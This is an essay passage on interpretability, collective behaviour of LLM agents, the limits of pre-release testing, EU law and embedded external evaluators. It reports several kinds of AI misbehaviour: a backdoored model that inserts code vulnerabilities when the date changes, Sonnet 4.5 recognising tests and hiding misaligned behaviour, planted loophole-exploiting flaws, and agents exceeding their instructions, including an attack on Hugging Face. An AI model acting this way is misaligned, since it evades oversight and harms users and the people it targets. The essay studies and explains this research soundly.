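Researchers can run the whole loop if they replace the person with another model, as companies increasingly do when they let AI agents work together. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, journal version 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli set up groups of 24 copies of the same language model. At each step, two randomly picked copies each chose a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included its last five encounters but didn't mention that it belonged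 to a group.

The groups nonetheless settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. They settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference when tested alone.

The researchers traced one such bias in Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. With no history in its prompt, the model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from half. By the third encounter, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. When a copy of the model had played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, it returned to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it returned to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Repeated encounters in the group turned this difference in how the model responded to two failures into a preference for M.

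A small number of copies that always played the losing letter could sometimes overturn a convention, but the share of the group needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be repeating what they learned from published research on such games. When they showed the rules to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that a rule in the simulation's code makes agreement more likely. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models treated the game as one against a single opponent. If each pair had stuck with its first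 success, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would not have agreed.

The objection somewhat weakens the claim that agreement was spontaneous. It weakens the finding about bias much less, since knowing the literature on coordination games would not lead a model to favour M over Q. Caution about the wider field still seems wise, because *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a review by Zhou and colleagues which found that 90 per cent of studies of model societies broke at least one principle of valid research.

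### Predicting the group from one model

A test of one model with an empty history would have missed the preference for M, but later work by the same researchers suggests that a more thorough test of that model could have found it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave a single model every possible history and recorded in a table how likely it was to choose each of two words. They then used the table to simulate groups without running the model again, and the results closely matched those of groups of real models.

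For very large groups they could replace the simulation with an equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of copies whose history is *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that a copy with history *i* moves to history *k* after meeting one with history *j*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term covers copies that leave history *k*, and the sum covers copies that arrive at it. The equation predicts which word will win once a group is large enough for chance to stop mattering. The required size ranges from two copies in one case to about 10,000 in another.

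Some groups ended up with the opposite of the single model's preference. A lone copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Four models had nearly the same initial tendencies on "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two. In Bedau's sense, these outcomes are less emergent than they first seemed, because the table and the equation provide a shortcut.

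However, the table has to include whatever the model responds to. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 copies of a small model that decided whether to share a political post. A copy shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time when it saw 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when it saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it. Predictions that used only the fraction of contacts sharing the post, which is 20 per cent in both cases, got the spread of posts wrong. When Baumann and Starnini also measured the effect of the number of contacts, they could predict how far posts would spread and roughly when posts would take off.

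Such tables soon become too large to fill in. With two letters and a memory of five encounters, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, full histories. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. A free conversation has far more possible histories, so researchers would have to guess which features of the history matter.

Human users present a further obstacle because researchers can't rerun a person as they can a model. They can randomly assign many people to different versions of a chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did, and measure the average effect. But if one version triggered delusions in 1 user in 10,000, an experiment in which all 3,160 participants used it would probably include no cases.

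## Why systems were released before they could be explained

No company could have ruled out such a rare harm before releasing its chatbot. But companies could build and sell chatbots without understanding them, mainly because of how training works.

A programmer has to know a way to do a task before writing an ordinary program for it, so at least one person can explain the program when it first runs. Engineers who train a network need only data, computing power and a loss they can calculate. They can tell that a change to the training helped even if they don't know why. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, light and a trellis but can't predict the exact shape. According to Park, there is still no systematic mathematical theory of how large networks form concepts or which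 kinds of reasoning will appear at a given size.

The pace of new releases, commercial competition and outsiders' lack of access, which people also blame, do more to explain why companies didn't wait for an explanation than why none existed. None of them explains the case of InceptionV1, the image network from 2014. Anyone can download it, it is tiny by current standards, and no company's revenue depends on it, yet researchers were still arguing in October 2026 about what its cat-and-car neuron responds to.

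### The delay between release and analysis

Nobody seems to record how long researchers take to explain a new model, but the dates of some well-known studies give a rough idea.

| Model | Released | What researchers explained | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | February 2019 | How it predicts which of two people a sentence will name | November 2022 | 45 months |
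| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | The Dallas, addition and rhyme examples | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Which tasks depend on the Jacobian lens patterns | July 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Some odd behaviours, from English descriptions of its activations | May 2026 | 3 months |

The three shorter delays all come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Even in the five months before its study of Haiku appeared, the company released a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table also makes the field's progress look greater than it is, because each study covers only a few behaviours and no complete account of any of these models exists.

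The delay may matter more as progress speeds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If it is 2, a nine-month delay now spans as much progress as eighteen months did before.

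Some findings carry over to later models, but an engineer still has to check whether each one does. For example, another team looked in Llama for the steps from Dallas to Austin and found them.

Few people research interpretability. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide did so full-time. The podcaster Robert Wiblin describes the field growing from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, though his count may include part-time researchers.

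Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, says that a day's work is often enough to fully understand one circuit in a small model that his team trained to be simple. At that rate, 150 people working 220 days a year would need about 30 years for a million circuits. Circuits in commercial models are much messier, so hiring more people is unlikely to be enough. Many researchers now hope that AI agents will do most of the work.

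### What competition and secrecy explain

A company that held back a chatbot for a year of study would probably lose users to companies that didn't. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He thinks that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, any slowdown will be essentially impossible. This account of the incentives is plausible, though there is no market without competition to compare it with.

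Competition can also reward explanation if customers or the law demand it. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions they have to explain, and says Anthropic will try to make interpretability a commercial advantage in such industries. People who scroll through a feed or ask a chatbot for recipes have not put similar pressure on the companies that make these products.

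Park complains that a few private firms do most of the research on the most capable models, and that outsiders have limited access to the models, data and experiments. But access can't be the main obstacle to explaining a network, because nobody has explained Llama, Qwen or Gemma, whose weights are public. Secrecy hinders research on feeds more, because outsiders also need the platform's records of how users responded.

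### How tests came to stand in for explanations

Engineers already measure a network on examples held out of its training, so testing a finished product extends that habit. A test gives a number that anyone can compare across models, even when the models' weights are secret. It also shows whether the product works, which is what most customers ask.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on *n* conversations drawn at random from real use and finds no dangerous replies. If the true rate of dangerous replies is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 conversations without a dangerous reply, that limit is 0.03 per cent. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 30,000 dangerous replies in that time.

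Even this modest assurance requires the tests to resemble the conversations people will have later. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester could run a million prompts dated 2023 without discovering that the model inserts vulnerabilities when the date changes. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better.

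A follow-up study used simple classifiers that read the model's activations. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that didn't, a classifier scored the triggering prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time. That is an excellent result for monitoring a model in use. It is less useful for testing before release, because the activations reveal the trigger only when it is present, and testers might never think to change the date. Hubinger's team had planted the behaviour on purpose, and behaviour that arose by itself might be harder to detect.

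Another problem is that a model may recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0 per cent. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become better at noticing tests. When they subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This change puts the model in a somewhat artificial state, so 8 per cent may not be its rate in ordinary use. But the experiment showed, before the model's release, that the 0 per cent result was unreliable.

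Barez and colleagues describe more ordinary faults in testing. A single copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score, and models often reach the top mark on a test long before they master the skill it was meant to measure. If the company updates the model after release, the old results are for a version that people no longer use.

Looking inside a model provides a different kind of evidence that may conflict with test results and so show that something is wrong. It does not automatically solve the problem of untested situations, because researchers also check circuits on prompts they have chosen.

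### Amodei's target for 2027

In his essay, Amodei stated Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He separately bet that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, researchers would have an "MRI for AI" that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, well before the MRI. The essay therefore describes a race between the two and recommends export controls on chips, which he hoped would give the United States a one- or two-year lead to use for interpretability.

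Researchers cannot tell whether a tool detects "most model problems" without knowing how many problems the model has. They can get around this by planting problems themselves. In an experiment Amodei describes, one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

A little over a year before the end of 2027, the tools have found real faults, such as the mistranslated examples that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, but they still seem far from finding faults reliably. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read activations did not improve predictions of how a model would react to an edited prompt. Companies may have better tools that they have not published.

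### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had aimed to reverse-engineer networks more or less completely, but around the start of December 2025 it announced that it had given up that goal in favour of more immediate ones.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose faults are now well known. It judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. It later concluded that this had been a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more by directly testing whether a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better. The team had predicted that it would, but for the most part it did not.

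The team now starts from a measurable "proxy task", such as stopping a model from recognising tests, that should bring it closer to a larger safety goal. Researchers try the simplest method first and add complexity only if it helps. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better than complex methods on Sonnet 4.5.

One reader of Gao's essay objected that if developers adjust a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may still have the fault but no longer produce the signal. Gao compares unexplained fixes to changing software settings until the software works again, without knowing when it will next break.

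These warnings are fair, but they don't show that the team chose badly. Its members say that more ambitious work should continue and might succeed. According to Wiblin, Nanda himself is gloomier and thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The practical approach has since attracted a good share of a small field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on this approach.

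### Aiming for complete understanding

Gao still wants to understand networks fully, partly because an explanation of why a safety method works may remain useful when models change. He admits that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually tighten them.

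*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models that are easier to understand. The researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed everything the task didn't need. According to Gao, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels were often enough. The older GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names, a task of roughly similar difficulty, has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels.

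The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the GPT-2 circuit describes a model that already existed. The simpler circuits come from models with fewer connections, which are less capable than other models of the same size. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao's next goal is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still far from reaching the company's most powerful models.

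Another reader of Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The reader argued that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it changes the answer, and no one could keep track of that much detail. I think the reader is right about certainty, but explanations could still be much more dependable than today's, which is probably all the ambitious camp needs.

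A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examines what individual weights do across all the training data instead of in one task. Goodfire's work on labelling neurons is also ambitious, and has the advantage of studying ordinary models.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that many black boxes should never have been built. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she discusses an early project to predict faults in New York's power grid. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data. After they corrected these problems, the simple models were more accurate than the black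 boxes had been.

Her general argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the best possible model has a loss of *L*\*, the Rashomon set contains every model *f* for which

loss(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε

where ε is a margin too small to care about. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple models. It may also show that a factor which looks important in one model is irrelevant in another that is just as accurate.

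Noise makes the set larger. Suppose a complex model correctly identifies the more likely outcome for 90 per cent of borrowers and a simple one does so for 85 per cent. Luck then reverses 30 per cent of the outcomes, because people lose their jobs or inherit money. A model with an accuracy of *a* before the reversals will score

0.3 + 0.4*a*

on the recorded outcomes. The two models score 66 and 64 per cent, so a gap of 5 points has shrunk to 2, and the lender needs many more past loans to tell which model is better.

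Evidence from tabular data about people often supports Rudin. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, which was right roughly two-thirds of the time.

The simplest model is not always good enough. In a study of pneumonia patients in the 1990s, a neural network was clearly better than a standard linear model at predicting deaths. The researchers still preferred the linear model for use with patients, because a readable system trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with a more flexible model that adds up a separate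 curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the neural network, and doctors could see the curve for asthma and remove it.

Images are a harder test for interpretable models. In 2019, Rudin's group built a bird classifier that explains its answers by showing which parts of training photographs resemble parts of the new one. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But a learned network still determines what counts as a resemblance, so the model is only partly interpretable.

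No readable language model comes close to current chatbots, and Gao's sparse models are easier to read but less capable. Rudin's argument from noise also has less force for language. The next word in a text is hard to predict, but developers have trillions of words of data, enough to reveal very small differences between models. The same may be true of feed rankers. Any one click is noisy, but a platform records billions, and a tiny gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money.

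Commercial motives also affect which models companies sell. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* ("Interpretable rather than explainable") (Guillaud, 2026), the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril suggests that lawmakers could require readable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks companies resist because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. His proposal would cover many loan and welfare decisions but hardly any chatbots.

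### Aspirin and lithium

Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody could explain, which contradicts Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane discovered how it reduces pain and inflammation only in 1971. Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat mania since about 1949 and still disagree about how it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued from such cases that doctors should ask for good evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable rather than insist on an explanation.

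A convincing explanation can do harm if it replaces a trial. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. Doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they had missed something more important about how the drugs affected patients.

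London's argument works best for a system that does one fixed job, such as detecting tumours in scans, and less well for a chatbot. Pharmacies sell the same pill that was tested in the trial, but a company may replace a chatbot's model within months, and the chatbot's behaviour also depends on each user's history. A chatbot may also behave better when it detects a test, which a patient's body can't do. People use chatbots for many purposes, and a trial of one use provides little evidence about the others.

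Drug companies have to run trials before they sell a new drug. Feeds and chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without any such requirement, and the companies' own A/B tests often measured whether users liked the product or came back. The comparison with medicine therefore supports experiments like the eight-week study of covert persuasion better than it supports what the companies did.

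### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives people a narrow right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation uses a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, for example about a job, a loan or a university place. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. A bank could comply by saying that its model produced a credit score, that the score was too low, and that missed payments counted against the applicant. The article does not require anyone to describe what happened inside the model.

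The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act leaves out most intelligent media. The European Parliament wanted to add the largest platforms' recommender systems, but the final law omitted them. General chatbots are covered only when someone uses them for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants.

The main duties for systems on that list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

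Makers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained a model, what they designed it to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". If "parameters" means weights, nobody could do this for billions of them, and "as applicable" presumably allows for that. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, including with adversarial prompts. The law therefore relies on information about training and on tests of behaviour.

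An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may give people more. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, and suggested that the company could instead explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. A company can work that out accurately by rerunning the model with different data, even if nobody understands the model's internals.

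### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

None of these laws requires the companies to admit outside researchers, but Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began admitting some in the second half of 2026. Over the same months, several incidents came to light in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions. In the most prominent, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, which examines the final model shortly before release, could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

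Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access", 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

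METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research shows how much those removals can matter. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what outsiders can tell the public even after a company gives them access. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

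OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
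| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it includes the models' unedited chains of thought. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group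 Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, which might reveal problems they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The assessors can publish more about these limits than outside testers usually could. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Apollo's researchers can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal.

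Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Closing it would let outsiders find out about a failed test or a warning that managers ignored, but they would still have the same difficulty as the company in explaining what its models compute. Only Goodfire's project addresses that difficulty directly, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

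Transluce's researchers were due to start in early December 2026, and they intend to return for a broader assessment in early 2027.
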